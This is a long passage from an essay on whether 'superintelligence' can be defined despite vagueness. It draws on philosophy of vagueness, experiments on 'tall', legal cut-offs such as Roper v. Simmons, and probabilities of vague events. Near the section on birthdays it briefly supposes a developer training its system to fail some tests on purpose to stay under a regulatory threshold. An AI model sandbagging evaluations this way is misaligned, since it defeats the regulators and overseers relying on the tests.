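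Braun and Sider treat the sorites argument like an argument with an ambiguous word. For example, all bats have wings, and the baseball player Barry Bonds swung a bat, but it doesn't follow that he swung something with wings. Nobody can assess this argument before deciding what "bat" means. Likewise, if "superintelligent" has the same cut-off throughout the sorites argument, one of the premises is false. If the cut-off shifts between premises, they may all be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

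Braun and Sider agree with the answer that people who have never studied philosophy often give to the sorites argument, "Define your terms". Critics of the word "superintelligence" make the same demand, which is reasonable when they are discussing a borderline system. Braun and Sider would call the demand "pointlessly fussy" when the case is clear.

Their theory applies to itself. "Legitimate" is vague, and so is "true" as applied to sentences, so by their own account every sentence in their paper is untrue. They accept this and reply that the sentences are approximately true, which is all they ask of anyone's sentences. They add that God could choose exact meanings for the words and state the theory truly. Someone who believes premise 1 can't reply that her sentences are approximately true, because she thinks a vague sentence has no meaning at all.

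The comparison with ambiguity is weaker. *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* points out that a translator can replace "bat" with two different words without losing any meaning, whereas no precise word means the same as "heap". Braun and Sider agree that vagueness and ambiguity are only analogous and that context rarely removes vagueness. They still have to persuade people that "snow is white" lacks a truth value for the same reason an ambiguous sentence does, and they concede that few people will say so.

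Paul Teller accepts that almost nothing people say is literally true, but his *Modeling Truth* (2016) treats exact truth as a useful idealization for understanding language. Whichever account is right, "system 1,000 is superintelligent" faces no greater problem than "snow is white" does.

### Complaints that a cut-off would not cure

Suppose a standards body ruled that an AI system is superintelligent if and only if it beats the best living specialists on at least 750 of 1,000 listed tasks. This would answer Raus's complaint that nobody can determine when a model has achieved superintelligence. It would also give Cate a dividing line, though he might disagree with where it was drawn. It would not answer three other published complaints.

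The philosopher Shannon Vallor denies that general intelligence is a real property. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* quotes a 2025 post in which she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. She argues that scientists can explain more by studying a range of separate capabilities. Giving the term a sharp boundary would not answer her objection. An eighteenth-century chemist could have defined "highly flammable" as containing at least 50 grams of phlogiston per kilogram, but nothing would have met that definition because phlogiston does not exist.

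The best reply is that the word needn't name a single property. 4 gravitons compares AGI to a word processor. Processing words involves many different capabilities, and people still pay writers, but everyone knows what a word processor is and how much it changed secretarial work. AGI could similarly be a product that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for employers to stop hiring people to do them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires great performance in nearly all domains, not a large amount of one underlying property, so a machine with many unrelated skills could meet it.

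This reply defends the word as meaningful, but it doesn't justify every claim that uses it. As 4 gravitons concedes, nobody can simply extrapolate the idea of general intelligence to any future machine. Predictions that treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing still need a defence.

Togelius complains that AGI can't be defined. His own best attempt at a definition already has a numerical cut-off. An AGI would do 90 percent of economically important tasks, except those that require physical manipulation, about as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He rejects this definition because technology keeps changing which tasks are important. Monks once copied books by hand, and desktop publishing later eliminated typesetters' jobs. If AGI means doing most of the work that people were paid for before the machine arrived, he argues, civilization has reached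 it several times.

He considers two ways to repair the definition. One is to limit the list to tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but he thinks such a famous concept should last longer. The other is to include every task that will ever become valuable, which would make the definition impossible to test because nobody knows what people will want in fifty years.

The first repair, a dated list of tasks, is better than he allows. Economists measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods, which they revise from time to time, and "inflation" is still a useful word. A dated list would likewise let people check a claim about AGI years later, if they kept the date attached. A word can also be useful even if nobody can define it. Wheeler finds it hard to see how anyone could make "chair" precise, since a thing can fall short of being one in so many ways, but people buy chairs without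 difficulty.

Togelius also objects that talk of AGI lets people avoid specifying which capabilities they mean and what effects those would have. This objection doesn't depend on whether a definition is possible. It is often a fair criticism of an argument, and the remedy is to name the capabilities.

The third complaint is about an argument that uses the word. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) accuses Bostrom of shifting between three senses of "intelligence" in his book:

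- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do
- a single measurable quantity, somewhat like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

According to the critique, Bostrom uses the broad first sense to argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, since designing AI is a cognitive task. He then switches to the second sense to argue that its intelligence would grow exponentially, because only a single quantity can grow in proportion to itself. He relies on the third sense to argue that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The critic finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine with all human cognitive abilities, including reflection on moral dilemmas and on its own desires, would still care only about paperclips.

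An argument that switches between the three senses of "superintelligence" equivocates, like one that concludes baseball bats have wings because bats do. It would still fail if a standards body gave each sense an exact threshold.

Bostrom's defenders can reply by using the first sense throughout. A reader who commented on the critique pointed out that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Growth can be exponential without a single quantity called intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has two skills, programming ($x$) and designing experiments ($y$), and that each improves in proportion to the other:

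$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = k\,x$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant. Both skills eventually grow like $e^{kt}$, as a single self-improving quantity would. Whether real skills help each other this much is an empirical question, and if they don't, growth may be far slower.

On goals, the same reader replied that some people with a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills have still wanted terrible things. Being able to reflect on a goal is different from being willing to give it up. These examples show that humans can combine great ability with bad aims, but not how often machines would.

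## How do speakers and laws handle words such as "tall" and "old"?

People call each other tall or old without agreeing on where either word starts to apply, and usually this doesn't matter. It does matter when a bartender has to decide whether a customer is old enough to buy a beer, or when a court has to decide whether a murderer was too young to deserve execution. Linguists have studied how speakers use such words without a clear boundary, and legislators have long drawn boundaries anyway.

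### The unstated standard

"Tall", "old" and "expensive" are gradable adjectives, which means that things can have the property to different degrees. On the standard account in linguistics, someone who says that Tom is tall is comparing his height with a standard that she leaves unstated:

$$x \text{ is tall in context } c \iff h(x) > \theta_c$$

Here $h(x)$ is the height of $x$, and $\theta_c$ is the standard in context $c$. The standard depends largely on the comparison class, so a jockey of 1.75 m is tall and a basketball player of 1.75 m isn't. It is higher than the class average, or about half of all men would be tall. Roughly, a man has to stand out, and how much height that takes depends on what the speaker cares about. Graff adds that people's purposes can be vague too, so knowing the speaker's purpose may not reveal a cut-off. For example, when she wants coffee in the morning, she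 can't believe that one drop less would leave her desire unsatisfied.

A speaker can be more precise by adding a measurement. "Tom is 1.83 m tall" compares his height with 1.83 m and leaves out $\theta_c$. As van Rooij points out in *Vagueness and linguistics*, a phrase such as "3 feet tall" is less vague than "tall". Such a phrase doesn't imply that the person is tall, since a very short man may be 1.5 m tall.

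Comparatives such as "taller" don't need the standard either. If Tom is 1.803 m and Sam is 1.800 m, Tom is taller than Sam, but it would be odd to say that Tom is tall compared with Sam, because a difference of three millimetres doesn't make him stand out.

*Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics* (Burnett and Sutton, 2020) contrasts "tall" with gradable adjectives such as "straight", "empty" and "wet", which have strict meanings that people can relax or insist on. People call a nightclub empty when a couple of guests are still there. But in an example from the linguist Christopher Kennedy, a rod with a one-millimetre bend is useless for an antenna that needs a straight one. A single drop makes a towel wet in the strict sense, though someone getting out of the shower may overlook it. "Tall" has no strict meaning, because there is no greatest possible height and merely having some height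 isn't enough to be tall.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to "greatly" exceed humans in "virtually" all domains. Both adverbs are vague in the same way as "tall", because they have no precise cutoff. A drafter could make the definition strict by deleting them, so that any lead would count as exceeding and a single exception would disqualify a system. But no machine could then qualify, because a competent adult can always force a draw at noughts and crosses.

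### A cut-off with a probability

The formula for "tall" contains one exact standard, but no speaker can name it, and two people in the same conversation may use different ones. Some researchers therefore treat the cut-off itself as uncertain. Suppose that for adult men it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man of height $h$ counts as tall is then the probability that the cut-off lies below $h$:

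$$P(\text{tall} \mid h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h - 180}{5}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. A man of 175 cm is one standard deviation below the mean cut-off, so his probability of counting as tall is about 16 percent. That probability rises to 50 percent at 180 cm and 98 percent at 190 cm. An extra millimetre makes the most difference at 180 cm, where it adds only 0.8 percentage points. This may partly explain why a millimetre never seems to matter.

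People also misjudge heights. *Vague judgment* (2017), which builds on early remarks by the French mathematician Émile Borel, combines this error with each speaker's subjective cut-off. Suppose an observer's height estimates also have a standard deviation of 5 cm. The combined standard deviation is then $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or about 7.1 cm. The chance that she calls the 175 cm man tall rises from 16 to 24 percent, and the chance that she calls the 190 cm man tall falls from 98 to 92 percent. Using a tape measure would restore the original figures, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the cut-off.

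The model also shows how much a listener learns from a vague word. Suppose she knows that men's heights average 176 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. If a friend then tells her that Tom is tall, her best estimate of his height rises from 176 cm to about 182 cm.

None of this settles whether "tall" has a boundary. An epistemicist can interpret the bell curve as ignorance about the one true cut-off, and a supervaluationist can interpret it as a range of admissible cut-offs.

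### Experiments on "tall"

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson, the epistemicist Williamson and a colleague (1999) surveyed 652 students at Italian universities to find out which picture fits ordinary speakers. About half the students gave the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and the others gave the greatest height at which it is false. In one of the studies, the average answers were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm, which left a gap of about 15 cm where the students were unwilling to commit themselves either way. For "old", the gap ran from 62 to 77 years.

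Bonini and colleagues attributed the gaps to ignorance. If people think a boundary exists but don't know where it is, and would rather withhold a word than misapply it, both groups will stay well away from the likely boundary. To test this, the researchers asked other students similar questions about something with an exact value, the average height of 30-year-old Italian men. The answers again left a gap, between 150.5 and 171.5 cm. The researchers concluded that people treat "tall" as if it had a sharp boundary that they can't locate.

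Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found a flaw in the wording. Students were told to give the smallest height that makes a man tall, but the sentence with the blank read "if his height is greater than or equal to". A student who thinks that 170 cm is enough can truthfully write 200 in that blank, because a man of 200 cm or more is certainly tall. They asked the questions about "tall" and "old" in Canada, first with the original wording and then asking only for the smallest or greatest value.

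| Average answer | Italy, original wording | Canada, original wording | Canada, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest height for "tall" | 179.6 cm | 182.5 cm | 166.9 cm |
| Greatest height for not "tall" | 164.1 cm | 177.3 cm | 173.5 cm |
| Lowest age for "old" | 76.6 years | 58.6 years | 38.7 years |
| Greatest age for not "old" | 62.3 years | 52.3 years | 43.7 years |

With the new wording, the gap for "old" disappeared and the answers for "tall" overlapped. But the new answers look strange. Few people would call a 167 cm man tall or a 39-year-old woman old, and the answers about the greatest height that isn't tall had a standard deviation of 68 cm, so some students must have written absurd numbers. The new question asked how short a man can be and still be "tall enough", which may have confused them. Serchuk and colleagues don't think such experiments can support any theory of vagueness,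 partly because the question presupposes an exact boundary. Some of their students left it blank or wrote that it was absurd.

They also point out that "average height" is often vague. Someone who describes a man at a party as average height is giving a rough impression. The Italian students may have treated the exact question as vague, rather than treating the vague question as exact.

In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier tested how people use "tall" without asking them for a boundary. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose apparent heights ranged from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in. The students marked four sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". Nearly all of them called the tallest man tall and the shortest man not tall, but they disagreed about the man who looked 5 ft 11 in (180 cm).

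| Sentence about the 180 cm man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46% | 45% | 9% |
| He is not tall | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| He is tall and not tall | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 54% | 42% | 4% |

These answers fit poorly with epistemicism. If the students believed in a hidden boundary, they should often have ticked "can't tell" and should have rejected "tall and not tall" as a contradiction. But more students accepted it than rejected it, and over half of those who said he was neither tall nor not tall also said he was both.

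Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strong meaning, "tall wherever one draws the line", and a weak one, "tall on at least one way of drawing it". On their account, people normally choose the strong meaning because it is more informative, so they reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" when a man is a borderline case. But nobody could be "tall and not tall" in the strong sense, so people interpret that phrase in the weak sense, which does describe a borderline case. The theory fits only some of the students well. Of the 34 who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 rejected each half on its own, as the theory predicts, while 19 called one half true and the other false.

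In the line-up, 45 percent of students rejected "he is tall" but only 25 percent accepted "he is not tall", so a newspaper could report either figure as the share who think he isn't tall. Pollsters who ask whether an AI system is superintelligent may run into the same difficulty. A respondent who says that a system both is and isn't superintelligent is probably describing a borderline case rather than contradicting herself.

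### Replacing maturity with a birthday

Legislators usually choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property they care about. Drinking laws use age as a proxy for maturity, because legislators can't leave bartenders to judge whether each customer is mature.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court had to defend such a proxy openly, which judges rarely have to do. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he and a friend broke into Shirley Crook's house, tied her up and threw her off a bridge. He had assured his friends beforehand that they could get away with it because they were minors. A Missouri jury recommended the death penalty. His later lawyers argued that he had been very immature and impulsive. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that no state may execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18.

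The U.S. Supreme Court majority gave three reasons for treating juveniles differently from adults: they are less mature and responsible, they give in more easily to pressure from others, and their characters are less settled. These are all matters of degree. The majority conceded that the differences don't disappear at 18 and that some younger people are already more mature than some adults will ever be. The Court still drew the line at 18 because American society already treats that age as the start of adulthood for many purposes.

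The argument for 18 is that some line is necessary and people already know this one. It doesn't show that 18 tracks maturity better than 17 and a half would. Almost every state used 18 as the minimum age for voting, serving on juries and marrying without parental consent. In 1989 the same court had allowed states to execute people for murders they committed at 16 or 17. It raised the minimum age to 18 in 2005, though nobody claimed that teenagers had become less mature since the earlier ruling.

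Legislators also draw different lines for different purposes. Missouri's juvenile courts had no jurisdiction over Simmons because he was already 17, so he was tried as an adult, but after the ruling he counted as a juvenile for the purpose of punishment. Americans can't legally buy alcohol until they are 21. Federal law protects workers against age discrimination from the age of 40, and most people become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65. Legislators chose 40 for the discrimination law because employers were already turning down applicants in their forties, though hardly anyone thinks that people become old at that age.

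A legal line can also create a sharp difference where there was none before. The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared Americans just under 21 with Americans just over it. If $Y$ is the outcome they measure, such as days of drinking or the death rate, and $a$ is age, the effect they want is the size of the jump at 21:

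$$\lim_{a \downarrow 21} E[Y \mid a] \;-\; \lim_{a \uparrow 21} E[Y \mid a]$$

The first term is the average outcome as age approaches 21 from above, and the second is the average as it approaches from below. Maturity, income and driving experience change gradually around that birthday, so they can't produce a jump, but the right to buy alcohol begins on the day itself. Carpenter and Dobkin found that the number of days people drank rose by 21 percent at age 21. The death rate rose by 9 percent, mainly because of car accidents, suicides and deaths directly related to alcohol.

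An arbitrary line can work even though people on either side are almost identical. People aren't noticeably wiser at 21 than they were a week earlier, but the law keeps some of them from drinking until then, and this saves some lives. The study doesn't show that 21 is the best age, since a limit of 20 or 22 would presumably also produce a jump in deaths at that age.

### Rules and standards

Legislators could have told bartenders to refuse anyone too immature to drink responsibly. Lawyers call such a law a standard, and a law with a fixed age a rule. Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is when someone decides what the law requires. If a law forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour, legislators have decided in advance how fast is too fast, and a court only has to find out how fast the driver was going. If it forbids driving at an excessive speed,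 the court also has to decide, after the event, what speed was excessive.

Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to investigate which speeds are dangerous before anyone breaks the law. Standards cost more to use. Every driver has to predict what a court would consider excessive, and every court has to work it out. Suppose that a rule costs $F$ more to write than a standard, and that each case costs $r$ to decide under the rule and $s$ under the standard. With $N$ cases, the rule is cheaper if

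$$N > \frac{F}{s - r}$$

If the research behind a rule costs $10 million, and a case costs $1,000 under the rule and $11,000 under the standard, the savings cover the cost of the research after 1,000 cases. Kaplow concludes that rules suit conduct that happens often in much the same way, such as speeding, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varies widely. Courts can make a standard more like a rule over time, because people learn from each decision how judges will treat the next similar case.

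Rules and standards also lead to different mistakes, and the justices in *Roper* disagreed mainly about these. In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued that at least some 17-year-old murderers are mature enough to deserve the death penalty, and that nobody had shown that juries can't judge a defendant's maturity. The majority feared that a brutal crime would distract jurors from the evidence of immaturity. The prosecutor had told the jury that Simmons's age made the murder more frightening.

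The disagreement depends partly on how many young murderers are as mature as adults and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 young murderers are that mature, and that juries judge maturity correctly 85 percent of the time. A rule that treats all 1,000 as immature makes 100 mistakes. The juries make 150, since they misjudge 15 of the mature defendants and 135 of the immature ones. If 300 of the defendants were mature, the rule would make 300 mistakes and the juries would still make 150. O'Connor could then say that juries are more accurate. But 105 of the juries' mistakes would expose an immature teenager to execution, which the rule never does. Someone who thinks this is far worse than sparing a mature murderer could still prefer the rule.

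Legislators could write a less crude rule, such as a speed limit that varied with the weather, the time of day and the condition of the tyres, but they would have to pay for the research and drivers would have to remember the limits.

### Laws that keep the vague word

Much of the law still relies on words such as "reasonable", often because a number would work less well. In *The Value of Vagueness* (2005), Timothy Endicott discusses an English statute of 1933 that makes it a crime to neglect or abandon a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury to health. A precise version might specify how many minutes a parent may leave a child alone. But the right number depends on the child's age and health, whether the stove is on, whether a neighbour is within earshot and many other things. With any list of permitted minutes, courts would convict some careful parents and acquit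 some negligent ones.

Jeremy Waldron (2011) argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* that a vague law can guide people, which some deny. His example is an Ohio law against driving faster than is reasonable or proper, given the traffic and the road. A driver who drives into fog can obey this law by thinking about what speed would be safe, which is what legislators want her to do. If the only rule were a limit of 55 miles per hour, she might keep driving at 55.

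The weakness of this argument is that people judge their own conduct generously. A driver who is late for work may persuade herself that 80 is reasonable. Police may also apply the standard unevenly, as when an officer finds 60 unreasonable only if he dislikes the look of the driver. Many places therefore combine a numerical speed limit with a ban on careless driving, so that police can stop a driver who is sure that 80 is safe as well as one who does 55 in fog.

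Waldron also doubts that everyone who asks for an exact line is entitled to one. In an earlier article about torture, he contrasts a taxpayer who wants to know exactly how much he owes with a husband who wants to know exactly how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence. The taxpayer has a fair complaint if nobody can tell him, but the husband should stay well away from the line.

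An AI company that wants to know how close it may come to building a superintelligence could resemble either man. If the technology is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, the company has little claim to an exact limit. If it is mostly harmless, a vague ban would needlessly deter useful work. So whether the company should get a precise limit depends partly on how dangerous the technology is, which is itself disputed. Waldron's argument is also weaker where a ban carries criminal penalties, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give fair warning.

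### From birthdays to superintelligence

Speakers can handle "superintelligent" much as they handle "tall". They can say which humans they are comparing the machine with, and replace the word with a measurement or a comparison when a system is borderline. Legislators can also choose a cut-off without showing that it is the true one, as the Supreme Court did when it drew a line at age 18.

But the standard account of "tall" starts from a single number, $h(x)$, and superintelligence has no agreed equivalent. A drinking age of 21 is stricter than one of 18, because anyone old enough under the first is old enough under the second. Two cut-offs for superintelligence may not be comparable in this way. One might cover a system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at negotiation but not a system with the opposite strengths, while the other did the reverse. Legislators who disagreed could not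 then settle on a figure halfway between their proposals, as they could with 18 and 21.

Age is also very easy to check, and nobody can change their date of birth or put off turning 21. Running an AI system through 1,000 difficult tasks takes time and expert judges, and the result depends on which tools the testers allow and how skilfully they use the system. A developer that faces a limit of 750 tasks could also influence the result by stopping development at 749 or training its system to fail a few tests on purpose.

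Legislators also have plenty of experience with young people. Thousands of Americans turn 21 every day, so economists can measure the effects of the drinking age, and legislators can change it if they don't like the results. Judges deciding what "reasonable" means can look up how other judges decided similar cases. But nobody has yet seen a clear case of superintelligence, so nobody can check whether a proposed cut-off would cover the dangerous systems. If people who fear superintelligence are right, nobody may be able to correct a cut-off that was set too high.

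Kaplow's argument about frequency favours a standard here. Very few companies could build a superintelligence, and the work of writing detailed rules is hard to justify for something that may happen only a handful of times. But a court usually applies a standard after the act, which would be too late if the act were catastrophic. Officials can avoid this problem by applying a standard in advance. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until regulators have judged it safe and effective, and they make that judgement without reducing "safe" to a single number. But they have trial results from patients who have taken the drug, and decades of experience with earlier drugs.

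## Can a vague event have a probability?

A weather forecaster who gives a 54 percent chance of more than 10 mm of rain tomorrow is unsure only about how much rain will fall. Someone who gives a 54 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is usually unsure both what AI systems will be able to do by then and exactly what they would have to do to count as superintelligent. Testing the systems in 2031 will show what they can do, but it may not settle whether the word applies. So it is unclear what, if anything, the 54 percent is a probability of.

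To help separate the two doubts, suppose the forecaster considers only three precisifications of "superintelligent", the cut-offs from the supervaluationism example (600, 750 and 900 wins out of 1,000 tasks). For each cut-off, she estimates the probability that somebody will build a system that reaches it by the end of 2030. She also weights each cut-off by how well it fits the word.

| Cut-off | Wins required | Probability by 2030 | Weight |
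|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 600 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 750 | 40% | 0.3 |
| Strong | 900 | 10% | 0.2 |

Her 54 percent is the weighted average of the three probabilities:

$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.54$$

A system with 900 wins has also passed the two lower cut-offs, so there are only four possible outcomes. There is a 20 percent chance that no system reaches any cut-off, a 40 percent chance that the best system reaches only the weak cut-off, a 30 percent chance that it reaches the middle one but not the strong one, and a 10 percent chance that it reaches all three. These are ordinary probabilities, since anyone can count wins. Philosophers disagree about what the weights measure and whether it makes sense to average with them.

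### What each theory makes of 54 percent

Epistemicists can treat 54 percent as an ordinary probability. The weights are the forecaster's credences, or degrees of belief, about where the hidden boundary lies. She is like someone who has bet on heavy rain but forgotten how many millimetres the bet requires.

Her average is correct only if where the boundary is doesn't depend on what companies build. It might depend on that in Williamson's version of epistemicism, because he thinks people's use of a word fixes its boundary. If systems with 650 wins became common and people refused to call them superintelligent, the boundary could move up. The forecaster can avoid this problem by saying she means the word as people use it now.

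The claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 has a 10 percent chance of being true on all three cut-offs and a 20 percent chance of being false on all three. For supervaluationists, the remaining 70 percent is the chance that the claim is neither true nor false. The chance that it is true on at least one cut-off is 80 percent, so on this view an honest forecast is a range from 10 to 80 percent.

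Hartry Field arrives at the same range by a different route in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. He proposes that a person's degree of belief in a claim should be the probability that the claim is determinately true:

$$Q(A) = P(\text{determinately } A)$$

The forecaster then believes to degree 0.1 that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and to degree 0.2 that it won't. Ordinary probabilities would add up to 1, and Field treats the missing 0.7 as a measure of how indeterminate the forecaster considers the question. She can still be certain that superintelligence either will or won't arrive by 2030. Field also suggests representing a belief by the interval from $Q(A)$ to $1 - Q(\text{not } A)$, which is 0.1 to 0.8 here.

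Unlike a margin of error, this range can widen as the forecaster learns more. If she found out for certain that the best system of 2030 will have 650 wins, her range would grow to 0–100 percent. She would know all about the system, but the claim would be true on one cut-off and false on the other two.

Some supervaluationists do use weights. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, add up the weights of the precisifications on which a sentence is true, and they prove that the totals obey the laws of probability. They suggest interpreting the total either as a degree of truth or as the sentence's "credibility", meaning how far a rational person should accept it. Even someone who thinks vague sentences are never true can use the credibility interpretation.

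For a degree theorist, 54 percent is an expected degree of truth. If the best system of 2030 reaches only the weak cut-off, "superintelligence has arrived" is true to degree 0.5, the weight of that cut-off. If the system also reaches the middle cut-off, the degree is 0.8, and if it reaches all three, the degree is 1. Multiplying each degree by the probability of its outcome gives the same figure as before:

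$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.54$$

*Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe 2016) describes Nicholas Smith's view that a person's degree of belief in a claim is always the claim's expected degree of truth. If the claim isn't vague, its degree of truth is either 0 or 1, so the degree of belief is an ordinary probability. If the person knows all the facts, the degree of belief equals the claim's degree of truth.

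The engineer Lotfi Zadeh had used the same idea decades earlier. In *Fuzzy sets* (1965), he graded how well numbers fit the description "much greater than 1". He gave 5 a degree of 0.01, 10 a degree of 0.2, 100 a degree of 0.95 and 500 a degree of 1. Three years later he defined the probability of a "fuzzy event" as its expected degree, an approach that *On the Expected Value of Fuzzy Events* generalizes. If a machine prints one of those four numbers at random, the probability that it prints a number much greater than 1 is the average of the four degrees, which by coincidence is also 0.54.

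Edgington's verities, which she describes as degrees of closeness to clear truth, also give 54 percent. She differs from Smith over combined claims. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains that Edgington uses conditional verity, the verity one claim would have if people decided to count another as definitely true. In the example, the claim that a system with 750 wins is superintelligent has a verity of 0.8, and the same claim about a system with 600 wins has a verity of 0.5. If people decided to count the 750-win system as superintelligent, they would rule out the strong cut-off, and the verity of the claim about the 600-win system would rise to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The verity of the claim that both are superintelligent is then 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5. This is right because anyone who counts the 600-win system must also count the 750-win system.

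### Fat and bald

Stephen Schiffer argues that being unsure about a borderline case is a different state of mind from being unsure about a fact. Wright (2006) discusses Schiffer's main example in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. In it, Tom Cruise gains weight while somebody plucks out his hairs one by one, until he is borderline fat and borderline bald. If an observer is 60 percent confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 60 percent confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, and the two claims are independent, she should be only 36 percent confident that both are true. But if she is inclined to degree 0.6 to call him fat, and to the same degree to call him bald, it seems reasonable for her to be just as inclined to call him fat and bald.

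If Schiffer is right, epistemicists have a problem. They think both kinds of doubt come from ignorance of facts, so on their view the observer's confidence should drop to 36 percent in both cases. Edgington has the same problem, because her verities also multiply when claims are independent.

A defender of probability could reply that the observer's judgements about "fat" and "bald" aren't independent. Someone who applies one word generously may apply the other generously too. If her standards for the two words always rose and fell together, the probability that he is both fat and bald would be 0.6, as Schiffer's example suggests. This reply is less convincing for words that have little to do with each other.

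Schiffer would split the 54 percent into two kinds of belief. By a method that MacFarlane sets out in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, the forecaster has an ordinary belief of 0.10 that superintelligence will arrive, which comes from the outcome in which a system passes every cut-off. She also has a "vagueness-related" belief of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.44, that it will arrive, which comes from the two borderline outcomes. Her ordinary belief that it won't arrive is 0.20, and her vagueness-related belief that it won't is 0.26. The four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires.

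Schiffer's rules for combining claims are less successful. When two claims are independent, he multiplies the ordinary beliefs in them but takes the lower of the two vagueness-related beliefs. MacFarlane applies these rules to the claim that Frank is bald and Mary is tall, and gets four numbers that add up to only 0.97. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between the two kinds of belief compelling. Wright is more doubtful that it can explain what vagueness is, because a neurological disorder might cause someone to have a vagueness-related belief that it will snow tomorrow.

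### Acting on the number

Smith rejects the split because people have to act on their beliefs. Someone who meets a dog that may be dangerous can't both back away slowly and run away screaming, so Smith thinks she must have a single overall degree of belief that it is dangerous. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* replies that two rational people can have the same preferences and overall degree of belief but make different decisions.

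Two people can agree that the chance of superintelligence is 54 percent and still have reason to make different decisions. Suppose that only a system with at least 900 wins would be dangerous, that it would do $1 trillion of damage, and that a $200 billion programme would prevent the damage. The forecaster gives such a system a 10 percent chance. For her the programme prevents an expected $100 billion of damage, so she shouldn't pay for it. Someone who thinks there is a 54 percent chance of a system with 1,000 wins, and otherwise no progress at all, should pay, because for them the programme prevents an expected $540 billion of damage.

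Smith could answer that they should act on their beliefs about the 900-win system rather than those about superintelligence. That answer saves his theory but makes the 54 percent irrelevant to the decision.

Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, questions whether people should average over vagueness. He imagines a selfish man, Alpha, who is about to enter a machine. Alpha can give up a last party to make an investment that will enrich whoever comes out. In one version, he has a 50 percent chance of surviving and a 50 percent chance of being destroyed and replaced by somebody else. Under the values Williams assigns to the outcomes, investing has an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so Alpha should invest.

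In the other version, the machine changes Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out is him. The possible payoffs are the same, but Williams sees no way to average them, because indeterminacy doesn't supply a probability. Williams defends a pattern in which Alpha, offered the same investment repeatedly, sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses. A forecaster who took a similar approach might report 80, 40 or 10 percent, but not 54, because that isn't the probability of reaching any of the cut-offs.

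### Where the weights come from

The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are invented, and a real forecaster would have trouble justifying hers. Swapping the weights of the weak and strong cut-offs would lower the forecast from 54 to 33 percent without changing what she expects of AI.

It is also unclear whose weights they should be. In Smith's theory, a claim has the same degree of truth for everybody, so two people who know Tek's exact height must believe to the same degree that he is tall. Keefe objects that Bob may use the word "tall" more generously than Cam. Daniel Lassiter treats the weights as one person's probabilities over the precise languages that people might be speaking. This allows Bob and Cam to differ, but it also means that two forecasters with identical expectations about AI could correctly report 54 and 33 percent.

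Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington never specifies what verities derive from. They derive verities from how concepts relate to each other, using a theory that represents concepts in a space. This seems promising for colours, because people can judge how close a patch is to a typical red and to a typical orange. It is harder for superintelligence, because nobody has seen a typical example and people haven't agreed on the dimensions of the space.

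Weights would be easier to measure if they described what people say. Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, recalls that Loginov suggested in 1966 that a degree of membership might be a conditional probability. For example, a degree of 0.5 could mean that a randomly chosen judge who saw a 600-win system would have a 50 percent chance of calling it superintelligent. The 54 percent would then be the probability that a randomly chosen judge will say in 2031 that superintelligence has arrived. That event has an ordinary probability, whichever theory of vagueness is right. But it depends partly on how people use the word "superintelligence", so its probability could rise because companies used the word more freely in their advertising.

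Giving a range doesn't require weighting the cut-offs, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. If a fourth cut-off at 500 wins had a 95 percent chance of being met, including it would widen the range to 10–95 percent, even if hardly anyone thought 500 wins were enough. In a weighted average, the same cut-off with a weight of 0.02 would raise the result by less than one percentage point.

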